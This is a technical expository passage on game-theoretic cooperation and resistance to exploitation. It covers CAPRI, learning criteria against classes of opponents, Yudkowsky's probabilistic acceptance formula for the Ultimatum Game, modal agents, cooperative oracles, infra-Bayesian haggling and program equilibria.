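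CAPRI needs the third round of memory to check that the other player is really making amends. With only two rounds of memory, Bob could defect twice for each punishment he accepted. He would earn 3, 3 and 0 in every three rounds while Alice earned 0, 0 and 3, so he would average 2 and she would average 1.

In larger groups, when one player defects against another, a third can't easily tell whether this is punishment for a mistake or a new attack. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* (Murase and Baek, 2020) extends CAPRI to any number of players. A friendly rival for n players has to remember at least n rounds, and this one remembers 2n − 1. With three players, it remembers five rounds and can restore full cooperation after any two mistakes. The proof that nobody gains by switching is the same as for two players.

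### Two opponents that look the same

A friendly rival cooperates with its copies and can't be beaten, but it may earn less than it could have against some other opponent. No strategy does as well as possible against both grim trigger and always-cooperate, which cooperates in every round. The best reply to always-cooperate is to defect in every round, which earns 3 per round. The highest long-run average against grim trigger is 2, earned by continuing to cooperate.

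Both opponents cooperate in every round until the agent first defects, so until then the agent learns nothing about which one it faces. The probability p that it ever defects is therefore the same against both.

| Opponent | Agent's average if it never defects | Agent's average if it ever defects | Highest average available |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always-cooperate** | 2 | At most 3 | 3 |
| **Grim trigger** | 2 | At most 1 | 2 |

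Against always-cooperate, the agent averages at most 2(1 − p) + 3p = 2 + p, which is at least 1 − p below the best possible average. Against grim trigger, it averages at most 2(1 − p) + p = 2 − p, which is at least p below the best possible average. These shortfalls sum to at least 1, so the agent falls short by at least half a point per round against one of the opponents. Choosing p to maximize the expected payoff would require knowing how common each opponent is.

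*Robert Axelrod*, a page of quotations from the political scientist whose tournaments made tit-for-tat famous, includes his more general claim that if future rounds matter enough, no single strategy is best against every opponent.

An agent that sees only moves can't tell a program that always cooperates from grim trigger without defecting, and against grim trigger one defection ends cooperation for good. An agent that could read its opponent's code would avoid this problem, since it could defect against the program that always cooperates and cooperate with grim trigger. The problem arises even if the agent is exploitable and the opponent wasn't designed with it in mind.

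With CAPRI, such a test can raise or lower a player's payoff. Suppose Alice plays CAPRI and defects by mistake. She then cooperates for one round to accept her punishment. If her opponent always cooperates, no punishment comes, and Alice defects from then on and earns 3 per round. If her opponent is grim trigger, the same mistake leaves both players defecting. Murase and Baek looked for strategies that exploit unconditional cooperators because such cooperators could otherwise spread through a population by chance and make it easy for defectors to invade.

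### Choosing whom to do well against

One way to judge a learning strategy is by its *regret*, which is how much more it would have earned by playing one fixed action throughout, if the opponent's moves had stayed the same. But an opponent that reacts to the agent would have moved differently. Suppose an agent cooperates with tit-for-tat for 100 rounds and earns 200 points. Defecting against those same 100 cooperative moves would have earned 300, so its regret is 100, even though tit-for-tat would have started defecting in the second round. Powers and Shoham (2004), in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that an agent that avoids regret must therefore defect against tit-for-tat.

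They propose that the designer instead choose a class of opponents for the agent to do well against. The agent must then meet three requirements, each to within a small margin ε:

- **Targeted optimality:** against any opponent in the class, it averages as much as the best reply to that opponent.
- **Compatibility:** against a copy of itself, it averages at least as much as it would in the worst Nash equilibrium that is not worse for everyone than another equilibrium.
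- **Safety:** against any opponent at all, it averages at least its security level.

For any positive ε and δ the designer chooses, the agent must meet each requirement with probability at least 1 − δ after enough rounds. The number of rounds needed may grow only polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ.

The safety requirement matters because an agent that learns to reply well to simple opponents can be vulnerable to cleverer ones. Chang and Kaelbling demonstrated this in *Playing is believing* with matching pennies, where a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and choosing heads or tails at random guarantees an average of 0. Their program played against a learner that gradually shifted towards whichever action had been scoring best. It used one policy as a decoy, waited for the learner to adapt, and then switched policies to take advantage. The program won about 0.08 per round on average, so the learner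 did worse than if it had chosen at random.

Powers and Shoham give an algorithm that meets all three requirements when the class consists of stationary opponents, which choose their moves with the same probabilities every round, regardless of past play. The number of rounds needed is proportional to 1/(ε³δ), so halving ε multiplies it by eight. They omitted the proof because it was too long. Powers, Shoham and Vu (2006), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, prove a similar result for any number of players. They also strengthen the requirement for copies of the algorithm playing each other. The copies must now reach an outcome where no player could do better without another doing worse, which rules out mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. For opponents that consider only the last k rounds, they outline a proof that another of their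 algorithms meets the new criterion.

The choice of class can lower an agent's payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply to any stationary opponent is to defect, so an agent that considers only such opponents will always defect. It then averages 1 against tit-for-tat, when it could have earned 2 by cooperating. The agent still meets the criteria, because tit-for-tat is outside the class and 1 is the security level.

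Expanding the set of opponents to those that remember the last k rounds adds tit-for-tat, but the agent then has to explore much more. Each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma has 4 possible outcomes, so there are 4ᵏ possible histories of length k, which is 1,024 for k = 5 and about a million for k = 10. The agent can't skip any of them, because an opponent might behave well only after one particular history.

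Exploration can also do permanent damage. Grim trigger belongs to the class even for k = 1, since it can be written as "cooperate if both players cooperated in the last round". An agent that tries out every history will eventually defect, and from then on it can get no more than 1 from grim trigger. Powers and colleagues recognize this problem and describe a pair of opponents that is even harder to deal with than always-cooperate and grim trigger. The pair consists of grim trigger and its mirror image, which cooperates until the agent *cooperates* and then defects forever. The agent's first move rules out the best payoff against one of the two.

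Their solution is to compare the agent only with the best reply still possible after an initial period of exploration. An agent that has provoked grim trigger and now averages 1 therefore counts as optimal. The criterion is achievable only because it excludes the loss that made it impossible to do best against both opponents.

In practice, an agent may do better by teaching its opponent than by exploring. For two-player games, Powers and colleagues added an opening phase based on a strategy called Godfather. Among the outcomes that give the opponent at least its security level, Godfather picks the one that is best for the agent and plays the agent's part in it. If the opponent doesn't play its part, Godfather holds it to its security level until it does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this amounts to tit-for-tat. The algorithm with the teaching phase did better than the others they tested in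 nearly every game. These results are averages over a particular collection of games and opponents, so they don't add to what the agent can guarantee.

Safety can also make an agent easy to take advantage of. If a driver in Chicken knows that the other will always get at least its security level, the first driver does best to go straight every time and leave the other to swerve. Powers and colleagues conclude that two safe algorithms can never be in equilibrium with each other in repeated Chicken. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, a safe agent can punish a defector at no risk, because defecting also guarantees its security level.

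### Partners that forgive every mistake

Grim trigger and its mirror image both punish the agent forever for a single move. But even when partners forgive mistakes, no agent can learn to do well with all of them, as Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) prove in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*.

They begin with a game in which the partners are unforgiving. Alice chooses a row and Bob a column, and the table gives Alice's payoff:

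| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **a₂** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One possible Bob plays b₁ as long as Alice plays a₁, but switches to b₃ forever if she ever plays a₂. Another plays b₂ as long as she plays a₂, but switches to b₃ forever if she ever plays a₁. Alice can average 2 with either of them if she knows which one she faces. If she doesn't, her first move rules out cooperation with one of them. The most she can then guarantee is 1.5, by tossing a coin to choose her first move and repeating that move forever.

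Loftin and Oliehoek then consider only partners they call *open-ended*. If Alice commits to one action with such a partner, she gets the same long-run average payoff no matter how she played before. She can therefore recover from any mistake, but there may be no limit on how long recovery takes.

This can happen even if Bob isn't perverse. In fictitious play, a well-known learning rule, a player chooses the best reply to the frequencies of the other player's past moves. If Bob follows this rule and Alice switches to a₂ after 1,000 rounds of a₁, he needs about another 1,000 rounds to switch too. After a million rounds of a₁, he would need about another million. So no fixed trial length is always long enough to show Alice how well a₂ would eventually do.

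The main theorem uses a game in which Alice and Bob each choose one of N actions, and Alice gets 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For every learning algorithm Alice might use and every δ > 0, there is an open-ended Bob against whom her average falls short of the best fixed action by at least

½[(N − 2)/N − δ]².

For N = 10 and very small δ, the bound is ½ × 0.8² = 0.32, in a game where the highest possible payoff is 1. As N grows, the bound approaches ½. For N = 2 it is 0, so the theorem is uninformative for games with only two actions.

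The proof constructs a different Bob for each kind of learner. Take N = 10 and ignore δ:

1. **Suppose Alice always settles on one action eventually.** If Bob plays at random, there is some round by which she has almost certainly settled. She settles on at least one of the ten actions with probability no higher than 1/10. Bob therefore plays at random until that round. Afterwards he matches this one action whenever Alice played it in the previous round, and otherwise still plays at random. Alice could have averaged 1 by always playing this action, but she has probably settled on another one, which averages 0.1. Overall she averages at most 0.2, a shortfall of at least 0.8.
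2. **Suppose Alice never stops switching.** Bob knows her algorithm, so he can work out how long she is likely to stay with her current action. He plays at random for that long, and would start to match her only after that. Alice nearly always switches too early and averages about 0.1, although any action would have earned 1 in the long run if she had stuck to it. The shortfall is about 0.9.
3. **Suppose Alice might do either.** Let γ be the probability that she never settles when Bob plays at random. The first Bob costs her at least 0.8 − γ, and the second at least 0.8γ. Whatever γ is, one of these is at least 0.36, slightly more than the 0.32 in the theorem's simpler formula.

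Loftin and Oliehoek also judge Alice by a more lenient standard, which is what a fixed action could still have earned after the worst possible start. The same bound applies, because these partners forgive any start. Powers and colleagues' approach therefore depends on assuming that the opponent's memory is limited, as well as on excusing the agent's early mistakes.

As with agents that read code, each learning algorithm fails with some partner, but a different algorithm might do well with that partner. The Bob constructed for a given algorithm may also be impossible to program, because he predicts when Alice will switch by simulating her until a switch has become likely enough. If she might never switch, the simulation may never end. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable algorithm does well with every computable open-ended partner.

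The result does not hold under stronger assumptions about Bob. Earlier algorithms succeed if the time needed to evaluate each strategy is fixed in advance, or grows slowly enough. But these assumptions exclude fictitious play and many other natural ways of learning, perhaps including Alice's own.

Loftin and Oliehoek would rather assume that Bob has good reasons to adapt. They could assume that he uses a complicated strategy only if, given his beliefs about Alice, no simpler one does as well. If Bob were sure that Alice would always play a₁, he would play b₁ every time, since threatening to switch to b₃ would gain him nothing. If he thought she was equally likely to play a₁ or a₂ throughout, adapting to her would still make sense. Alternatively, they could limit how many levels deep Bob goes in reasoning about Alice's reasoning about him. Loftin and Oliehoek don't have an algorithm with a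 guarantee under either assumption.

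## How can an agent resist exploitation when the gains can be split in many ways?

The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has only one outcome in which both players cooperate, so an agent can protect itself by never cooperating with a defector. Most bargains have many cooperative outcomes, and the players prefer different ones. An agent can then always get more than its security level while its opponents take nearly all the gains.

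Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, gives an example in which two agents read each other's code and play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs used here, defecting in every round gives each agent a total of 4 if both do it, and cooperating in every round gives each a total of 8 if both do it. Suppose the opponent will cooperate in three rounds and defect in one if the agent cooperates in all four, and will otherwise defect every time. Accepting gives the agent 6 and the opponent 9, while refusing gives both of them 4. Accepting therefore looks better, but opponents who know that the agent accepts such terms will never offer it anything better.

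Yudkowsky therefore defines exploitation relative to a fair outcome, here 8 each. A player should get less than their fair payoff only if the opponent also gets less than theirs. He assumes that each player has some definition of the fair outcome and doesn't say how to find it.

The condition leaves room for compromise with someone who defines fairness differently. A player can prepare a list of outcomes that starts with the one it considers fair and gets worse for both sides, such as 100 each, then 98 for the player and 99 for the opponent, then 96 and 98. The opponent prepares a similar list, and the two lists may have an outcome in common. Opponents gain nothing by pretending to have a skewed idea of fairness, because every step down the player's list leaves them worse off too.

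### Dividing ten dollars

In this version of the Ultimatum Game, a proposer offers a responder from $1 to $9 out of $10. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps the rest. If the responder refuses, both get nothing.

A responder who accepts every offer is sure of getting at least $1, and no other policy guarantees more. But a proposer who predicts this policy will offer exactly $1. The same proposer would offer $5 to a responder who refuses anything less. However, if a proposer offers $4.99 because they honestly believe it is fair, this second responder will refuse and both players will get nothing.

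The solution is to refuse unfair offers only some of the time. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2013 post suggested this, and Yudkowsky's wiki page *Ultimatum Game*, last updated in 2016, gives a formula. *Probabilistic Negotiation* works through the case of a proposer who keeps $6 when $5 is fair. If the responder accepts with probability p, the proposer averages 6p dollars, which is less than $5 when p is below 5/6. At exactly 5/6, the proposer would have no reason to prefer the fair offer, so the responder accepts slightly less often than that. Similarly, if the proposer keeps $7, the responder should accept with a probability below 5/7.

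Yudkowsky's formula for the probability of accepting an offer of q dollars, when q is less than 5, is

p = (5/(10 − q))^1.01.

The exponent is a little above 1, so the proposer's average payoff falls slightly with each extra dollar the proposer demands above a fair share. The last column of the table gives the acceptance rates that Yudkowsky quotes from an experiment with people.

| Offer | Probability of accepting | Proposer's average | Responder's average | How often people accept |
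|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | 96% |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 | 79% |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 | 45% |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | $1.24 | 27% |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 | 20% |

People reject low offers much more often than the formula prescribes. Yudkowsky suggests that this could make sense if some responders accept low offers too readily. Suppose most responders accept $3 with probability 70%, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average, but a few accept it with probability 90%, which gives $6.30. If more than 1 in 14 responders are in the second group, offering $3 to everybody earns the proposer more than offering $5, so the other responders have to refuse more often to compensate.

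Many other policies make the fair offer the proposer's best choice. In the discussion of Samin (2024), *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, a commenter proposes accepting with a probability equal to the share offered. The proposer then does best by offering half. But the responder accepts $4 only 40% of the time and, if the policy is applied literally, rejects half of all fair offers. Under Yudkowsky's formula, the responder accepts almost as often as possible without making low offers profitable.

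He does not derive it from a theory of rational choice, and says that nobody has derived a solution to this problem from scratch in any plausible formal system.

### When both players are sincere

Suppose the proposer and responder sincerely disagree about what is fair: the proposer thinks a 6:4 split is, and the responder thinks 5:5 is. If the proposer offers $4 and the responder uses the formula, the chance of refusal costs them a combined $1.68 on average. If their ideas of fairness differ by only a cent, they lose about two cents on average. A responder who always refused offers it considered unfair would lose them the whole $10 in either case.

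Some waste seems hard to avoid. Stuart Armstrong proved that no bargaining solution can both remove every incentive to lie about one's preferences and always reach the Pareto boundary, the set of outcomes where neither player can gain unless the other loses. Yudkowsky proposed his solution in response to this proof.

In the discussion of the 2013 post, Armstrong proposed a less wasteful alternative, in which each player gets what the *other* player considers that player's fair share. In the example, the responder gets $4, the proposer gets $5, and only $1 goes to waste. But a player's idea of fairness then has no effect on their own payoff, so a player with the slightest wish to harm the other could cut the other's share without losing anything. Under Yudkowsky's approach, a player who does this always lowers their own payoff too. Making that loss larger gives better protection, but it also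 makes two sincere players waste more.

The formula also works for a responder with an outrageous idea of fairness. For example, a responder who considers $8 fair can accept a lower offer of $q with probability just under 2/(10 − q). If the proposer takes that policy as given, their best offer is $8. A commenter in *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum* describes this case and calls it a threat, though he thinks threats can be good. The proposer can also randomize, offering $8 only some of the time. Yudkowsky likewise suggests that if a responder accepts only $9, the proposer should offer $9 at most 55% of the time, so that the responder averages less than $5.

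Another weakness appears when the proposer can keep making offers after a refusal. Suppose the responder applies the formula to each offer separately, and the proposer starts at $1 and raises the offer by $1 after each refusal, up to $5. Each offer below $5 is worth almost $5 to the proposer on average, even without the chance to try again. With that chance, the proposer averages about $8.33 and the responder about $1.67.

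A commenter on Samin's post suggests refusing all further unfair offers after refusing one. Someone replies that a proposer could then offer $1, which has about an even chance of being accepted, and offer $5 if it is refused, for an average of $7 to the proposer. They recommend refusing everything until the proposer makes a final offer, and only then randomising. A later commenter objects that a proposer may return with a better offer for an honest reason, such as having learned that the goods are worth more, and the responder can't always tell.

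The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, is pursuing an approach that doesn't require the players to agree on what is fair. CLR's research agenda (2026) concerns *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to the way agents bargain that make all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. One idea is to make conflict less harmful while the agents commit to bargain as if it were as harmful as before. For example, the players could agree to receive $1 each after a refusal. Both would gain from this if neither changed their offers or acceptance rates. But if the responder kept its acceptance rates and the proposer changed its offers, the proposer could earn about $5.16 by offering $4, so it would again profit from being greedy.

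### The cost of discouraging greed

Unexploitability and optimality conflict here too. If a responder's policy makes a fair offer pay the proposer more than a greedy one, the responder must accept an offer of $4 with probability below 5/6, because a fair offer earns the proposer at most $5 and an accepted $4 offer earns the proposer $6. Against a proposer who offers $4 regardless of the responder's policy, this responder averages less than $3.33 but would earn $4 by always accepting.

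| Responder's policy | Average from a proposer who predicts the policy | Average from a proposer who always offers $4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept everything** | $1 | $4 |
| **Refuse everything below $5** | $5 | $0 |
| **Yudkowsky's formula** | $5 | $3.33 |

The formula falls furthest short of the best reply, by 86 cents, against a proposer who always offers about $3. Against one who always offers $1, it averages 55 cents, less than the $1 that the responder could have guaranteed. No responder in this game can both make greed unprofitable and guarantee its security level. An agent can do both in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting is the best reply to a defector.

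If a responder that can read code accepted low offers from proposers who can't change and refused them from those who can, every proposer would have a reason to become one who can't change. Yudkowsky therefore makes the response depend on where the proposer came from. One shouldn't refuse a field because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain, since the field won't yield more to people who refuse. But one should refuse a robot that somebody designed to make unfair demands, because giving in encourages people to build more of them.

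People seem to make a similar distinction. Yudkowsky cites a finding by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) that responders accept $2 much more often when they know that the experimenter didn't allow the proposer to offer more. This fits his account, but people can't read each other's code, so it doesn't show that they reason as his agents do.

In practice, it can be hard to tell where an offer came from. One of Samin's commenters notes that drivers swerve to avoid boulders, so an agent has a reason to make itself look like a boulder. Samin agrees that one should swerve for natural boulders, but not for a boulder that someone set rolling to make people swerve. Another commenter says companies already do something similar when they have staff with no authority to negotiate handle complaints.

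Another objection is that the proposer can make the same argument as the responder. A responder benefits from a fixed policy that proposers adapt to, and a proposer benefits in the same way from a fixed offer. If both refuse to adapt, they may get nothing. Yudkowsky's proposal relies on both players having similar ideas of what is fair. The commenter who raised the objection doubts that the reasons to expect this are strong enough to rule out harmful threats.

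### Losing to a rock

*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*, a post on LessWrong, uses this conflict to argue against every decision theory. It focuses on *logical decision theory* (LDT), a family of theories that includes functional and updateless decision theory.

The argument uses a symmetrical ultimatum game, which is Slepnev's number-writing game with a minimum of $1. As before, both players get nothing if their numbers add up to more than 10. One possible player is a rock with "$9" painted on it. Let X be any agent:

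1. **Suppose X always names $1 against the $9 rock.** Now consider the problem of playing against X. When X itself faces this problem, it plays a copy of itself, and by symmetry it averages at most $5. The rock gets $9.
2. **Suppose X sometimes names more against the $9 rock.** Now consider the problem of playing against that rock. X gets nothing whenever it names more than $1, so it averages less than $1. A rock with "$1" painted on it gets $1.

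Either way, some rival does better than X on some problem. Case 2 covers an agent that, in the spirit of Yudkowsky's proposal, names $1 against the $9 rock with probability just under 5/9. This agent averages about 44 cents less than if it always named $1, and the rock averages less than $5.

Commenters replied that case 1 isn't a fair problem, because an LDT agent may give in to a natural rock but refuse to give in to an agent that copies the rock. The payoff then depends on how a player came to name $9 as well as on the number. The post's author answered that it would be odd to call LDT the best theory for fair problems if playing against an LDT agent doesn't count as one. The commenters' objection also doesn't help with case 2, since the rock names $9 whoever it plays against.

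Others argue that the rock's success gives nobody a reason to become a rock. Samin notes that if we built an AI system to act like the $9 rock, LDT agents would recognise why we had built it, and the system would average slightly less than $5. If nobody made the rock, no one profits from its $9. Another commenter compares the argument for becoming a rock to calling it rational to buy a particular lottery ticket because it won.

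These replies are good reasons not to prefer the rocks. The $9 rock gets nothing against a copy of itself, and the $1 rock never gets more than $1. But the replies don't refute the argument, which claims only that no agent does best on every problem. The two problems are like playing repeatedly against always-cooperate and grim trigger, except that here the agent may know exactly which opponent it faces. Even so, if it adapts to an unyielding opponent, it becomes an agent that others can profit from by not yielding.

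### Modal agents in other games

Mennen's *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* extends modal agents to any game with finitely many players and actions. An agent has one formula for each action it can take, and in every case exactly one of the formulas is true.

One discouraging result is that matching pennies has no Nash equilibrium when players submit modal agents, even if they pick those agents at random. All modal agents can be put in a list, so for any probability distribution over them, some finite set contains the chosen agent with probability as close to 1 as we like. The other player can submit an agent that beats every agent in that set. Each player can therefore win almost every time if they know the other's distribution, which rules out an equilibrium. Mennen solves this by letting the agents themselves randomise, and proves that an equilibrium then exists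 in every such game.

Strict unexploitability can lower both players' payoffs. In a modified Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting on a cooperator yields 10 instead of 3, and the other payoffs stay the same. Two deterministic unexploitable agents get at most 2 each. If each player instead had an even chance of being the one who exploits the other, both would average 5.

They can arrange this without a shared coin. The first player picks X₁ or X₂ at random, and the second picks Y₁ or Y₂. Mennen defines the four agents so that X₁ exploits Y₁, X₂ exploits Y₂, Y₁ exploits X₂ and Y₂ exploits X₁. Each player then gets 10 half the time and 0 half the time. But DefectBot exploits both X₁ and X₂, so the second player would switch to it.

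To prevent this, Mennen replaces each agent with an infinite sequence of agents of rising rank, which also check how the opponent fares against earlier agents in the sequences. He proves that the players can then average 5 each in equilibrium, but that neither can average more than 2 in equilibrium if the agents are deterministic and their ranks have an upper limit. The agents that average 5 are strictly exploitable, although they do far better than the security level.

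Mennen's general theorem for agents that randomise is closer to bargaining. It starts with any equilibrium of the original game and an outcome that is better for everybody. Each agent plays its part in the better outcome if it can prove that the others will play theirs, and otherwise plays its part in the original equilibrium. By Löb's theorem, the agents reach the better outcome. Mennen proves that these agents are also in equilibrium, and that no alternative is better for everyone unless the players choose their agents at random.

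The theorem assumes that all agents were built for the same better outcome. If the players prefer different better outcomes, the proof doesn't determine which one to choose, and agents built for different outcomes don't get the proofs they need. Mennen leaves open whether every game has an equilibrium that is Pareto optimal even when players may choose their agents at random. He finds this plausible, but in the modified Prisoner's Dilemma such an equilibrium requires agents of unlimited rank, and he isn't sure how to interpret that.

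### Outcomes that everyone accepts

*Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) formalises Yudkowsky's idea for any number of players. Each player has a *fair set*, the set of outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited. An outcome specifies the probability with which each player takes each action. The procedure is to find the outcomes in everybody's fair set and choose one that is Pareto optimal among them.

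It isn't obvious that any outcome lies in all the fair sets, so Garrabrant restricts what a fair set can be. Whatever the others do, a player must have at least one response that would leave them feeling unexploited. If two responses qualify, so must any mixture of them, and the set of such responses must satisfy a continuity condition. The proof then has two steps:

1. Map each outcome to the combinations of responses that the players would find acceptable, given what the others do in it. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem applies to maps of this kind, and guarantees an outcome that is among its own acceptable responses. That outcome is in everybody's fair set.
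2. The outcomes in all the fair sets form a closed and bounded set, so some of them are best for player 1. Among those, take the ones that are best for player 2, and so on. Any outcome that remains at the end is Pareto optimal among the acceptable ones.

Garrabrant's examples use the Prisoner's Dilemma with 1 subtracted from each payoff used here. If each player objects only when the other gets more, the acceptable outcomes are those in which both cooperate with the same probability. The best of these is the one in which both cooperate with certainty, which gives each player 2.

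In a second example, each player thinks it fair to cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give them 2.1 points and the other player 1.8. Each also insists that for every point they fall short of 2.1, the other must fall at least 0.1 points short of 1.8. They end up cooperating with probability 23/30, or about 77%, and get about 1.77 points each. Because they disagree about what is fair, each gets 0.23 points less than the 2 they would get from full cooperation, but still much more than the 1 they would get from mutual defection.

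Garrabrant proves that a suitable outcome exists. He assumes that all the players follow the procedure and that something picks one outcome for them if several qualify. This choice can matter a great deal. For example, if player 2 is CooperateBot and considers any outcome fair as long as it cooperates, player 1 may cooperate with any probability, and every such outcome is Pareto optimal.

A later post in the series, *Cooperative Oracles: Stratified Pareto Optima and Almost Stratified Pareto Optima*, describes a more serious problem that arises with a third player who can't do anything but whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two players' payoffs. Any change that helps the first two hurts the third, so every outcome is Pareto optimal, and the procedure may select mutual defection. The post generalises the procedure to deal with such players. Garrabrant has since said that he doesn't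 intend to return to the subject, though another researcher continued the work.

### Bargaining by lowering one's demands

In the proposals so far, each agent's idea of fairness comes from outside. In *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, which develops an idea of Vanessa Kosoy's, agents instead reach a bargain by learning, as they play a repeated game in which they see only each other's moves. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning in which a hypothesis can leave part of the environment's behaviour unspecified, so an agent can learn something about an opponent too complicated for it to predict fully.

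Each agent has a finite list of hypotheses about what the others might do. It discards those that past moves have refuted, picks a remaining hypothesis under which it can earn the most, and plays the best strategy under that hypothesis until a move refutes it. Then it picks again. An agent therefore begins with high demands and gradually lowers them.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents start by defecting in the hope that the other will always cooperate. When this fails, they try less ambitious hypotheses. Some of these involve a "password", a sequence of moves that, once one agent plays it, makes the other cooperate for as long as the first does. If both agents finish a password at the same time, each sees its hypothesis confirmed and they keep cooperating.

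The post proves that if one of a single agent's hypotheses is true, the agent gets at least the payoff which that hypothesis guarantees, as future rounds come to matter almost as much as the present one. Every agent's list of hypotheses includes the one that the others may do anything, which is always true, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma the agent gets at least its security level of 1 in the long run. The proof assumes that an agent can always return to the starting point of a hypothesis, which rules out opponents such as grim trigger.

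The post conjectures that when two such agents meet, either they end up close to a Pareto-optimal outcome, or one of them gets only its minimax payoff while the other plays a best reply. The supporting argument is informal and covers only hypotheses without probabilities. In a review, Kosoy, who guided the work, calls the idea potentially important but says there is "not even a rigorous conjecture at present" about when agents would converge in this way. The post also gives a three-player example in which the outcome isn't Pareto optimal.

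Even if the conjecture is true, the agents may not share the gains equally. Two similar agents would probably settle on mutual cooperation. If one agent has slightly fewer ambitious hypotheses, it lowers its demands sooner, and the other will probably get to defect against it some of the time. If the difference is very large, the less ambitious agent soon settles for a payoff of 1, and the other most likely gets 1 as well, though it could get as much as 2.5. A designer therefore has some reason to make an agent hold out longer than its opponents, but if it holds out much longer, both agents can lose the gains from cooperating.

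## How can agents be ranked when none is best against all?

No agent gets the highest payoff against every opponent, and no modal agent dominates another. A usable standard must be weaker than dominance or being best against every opponent, but still separate good agents from bad ones.

### Belonging to an equilibrium

One option is to require only that an agent be part of some program equilibrium. Among deterministic programs, this rules out every exploitable agent. But it admits DefectBot and CliqueBot as well as FairBot and PrudentBot.

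Folk theorems for program games show how many outcomes these equilibria allow. Oesterheld describes them as theorems about which payoffs the players can get in equilibrium, and notes that Rubinstein and Tennenholtz each proved one using programs like CliqueBot. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the construction is short:

1. The players agree on two probabilities of cooperating, p for the first player and q for the second.
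2. Each submits a program that cooperates with the agreed probability if the opponent's text is the agreed one, and otherwise defects.
3. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1.

The programs are therefore in equilibrium whenever both players average at least 1. Their averages are 1 + 2q − p and 1 + 2p − q, so this condition holds as long as neither p nor q is more than twice the other.

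| p | q | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Two players who cooperate only a tenth of the time are in equilibrium, and so is a pair in which one player takes all the gains.

Many pairs of programs remain even if we keep only the equilibria in which both players always cooperate. A commenter on the announcement by Barasz and colleagues points out that FairBot is in such an equilibrium with any unexploitable program that cooperates with it, and that infinitely many other pairs do just as well. He sees no reason to prefer the pairs that include FairBot.

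Critch's stricter definition requires that every switch to another program lower the payoff of the player who switches. This excludes FairBot, because its partner could switch to CooperateBot and still get 2. It also excludes any program that treats a copy of its partner with an added comment like the original, because switching to that copy leaves the partner's payoff unchanged. CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, meets the definition, so it favours the narrowness that FairBot was meant to avoid.

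### Averaging over opponents

Another option is to assign a probability to each opponent and rank agents by their average payoff. TrollBots then make no difference to the choice between FairBot and PrudentBot, since both get 1 from them. The opponent that matters here, labeled "copier" in the table, cooperates exactly when PA proves that the other agent cooperates with CooperateBot. The table shows three agents' payoffs against six opponents, and three possible mixes of 100 opponents.

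| Opponent | CooperateBot gets | FairBot gets | PrudentBot gets | Mix 1 | Mix 2 | Mix 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| **Copier** | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| **TrollBot** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 60 |
| **DefectBot** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| **PrudentBot** | 0 | 2 | 2 | 30 | 30 | 5 |

PrudentBot averages 1.80 in mix 1 and 1.70 in mix 2, while FairBot averages 1.75 in both. PrudentBot does better exactly when CooperateBots outnumber copiers.

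TrollBots affect whether unexploitable agents outscore exploitable ones. In mix 3, CooperateBot averages 1.70, PrudentBot 1.35 and FairBot 1.30. CooperateBot outscores FairBot whenever the number of TrollBots exceeds the number of DefectBots plus twice the number of PrudentBots.

Every agent comes first in some mix of opponents. A commenter on the announcement imagines "servants" of an agent X, agents that cooperate if the opponent's text is exactly X's and defect otherwise. If more than three quarters of the opponents are X's servants, X averages more than 1.5 and every other agent averages less, even if X is CooperateBot.

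Another commenter suggests making opponents with short programs more likely. Suppose each extra bit of code halves an opponent's probability. If a copier needs 20 more bits than CooperateBot, it is about a million times less likely, which favours PrudentBot over FairBot. But a program's length depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in instruction for copying the opponent's move against CooperateBot, the copier could be as short as CooperateBot.

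Even with fixed probabilities, there may be no best program. For any program p, let Z_p be an opponent that first runs the agent's program to see how it acts against Z_p. If the agent cooperates, Z_p cooperates. If the agent defects, Z_p runs p and cooperates if p halts. Running forever counts as defecting.

An agent gets 2 for cooperating with Z_p, and for defecting it gets 3 if p halts and 1 if it doesn't. Doing best against all these opponents therefore requires deciding whether p halts for every p, which no program can do. Suppose the only possible opponents are the Z_p, each with some positive probability. Every program gets less than it could against some Z_p. Adding a line that makes the better choice against that opponent raises the program's average payoff, so no program has the highest average.

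An author can get as close as they like to the best possible average by including a long enough list of right answers. But no general method can produce these lists, because such a method would also reveal which programs halt.

Averaging also requires a source for the probabilities. If the opponents' authors choose their programs by average too, each author's probabilities depend on what the others submit, which leads back to equilibria.

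### Natural opponents

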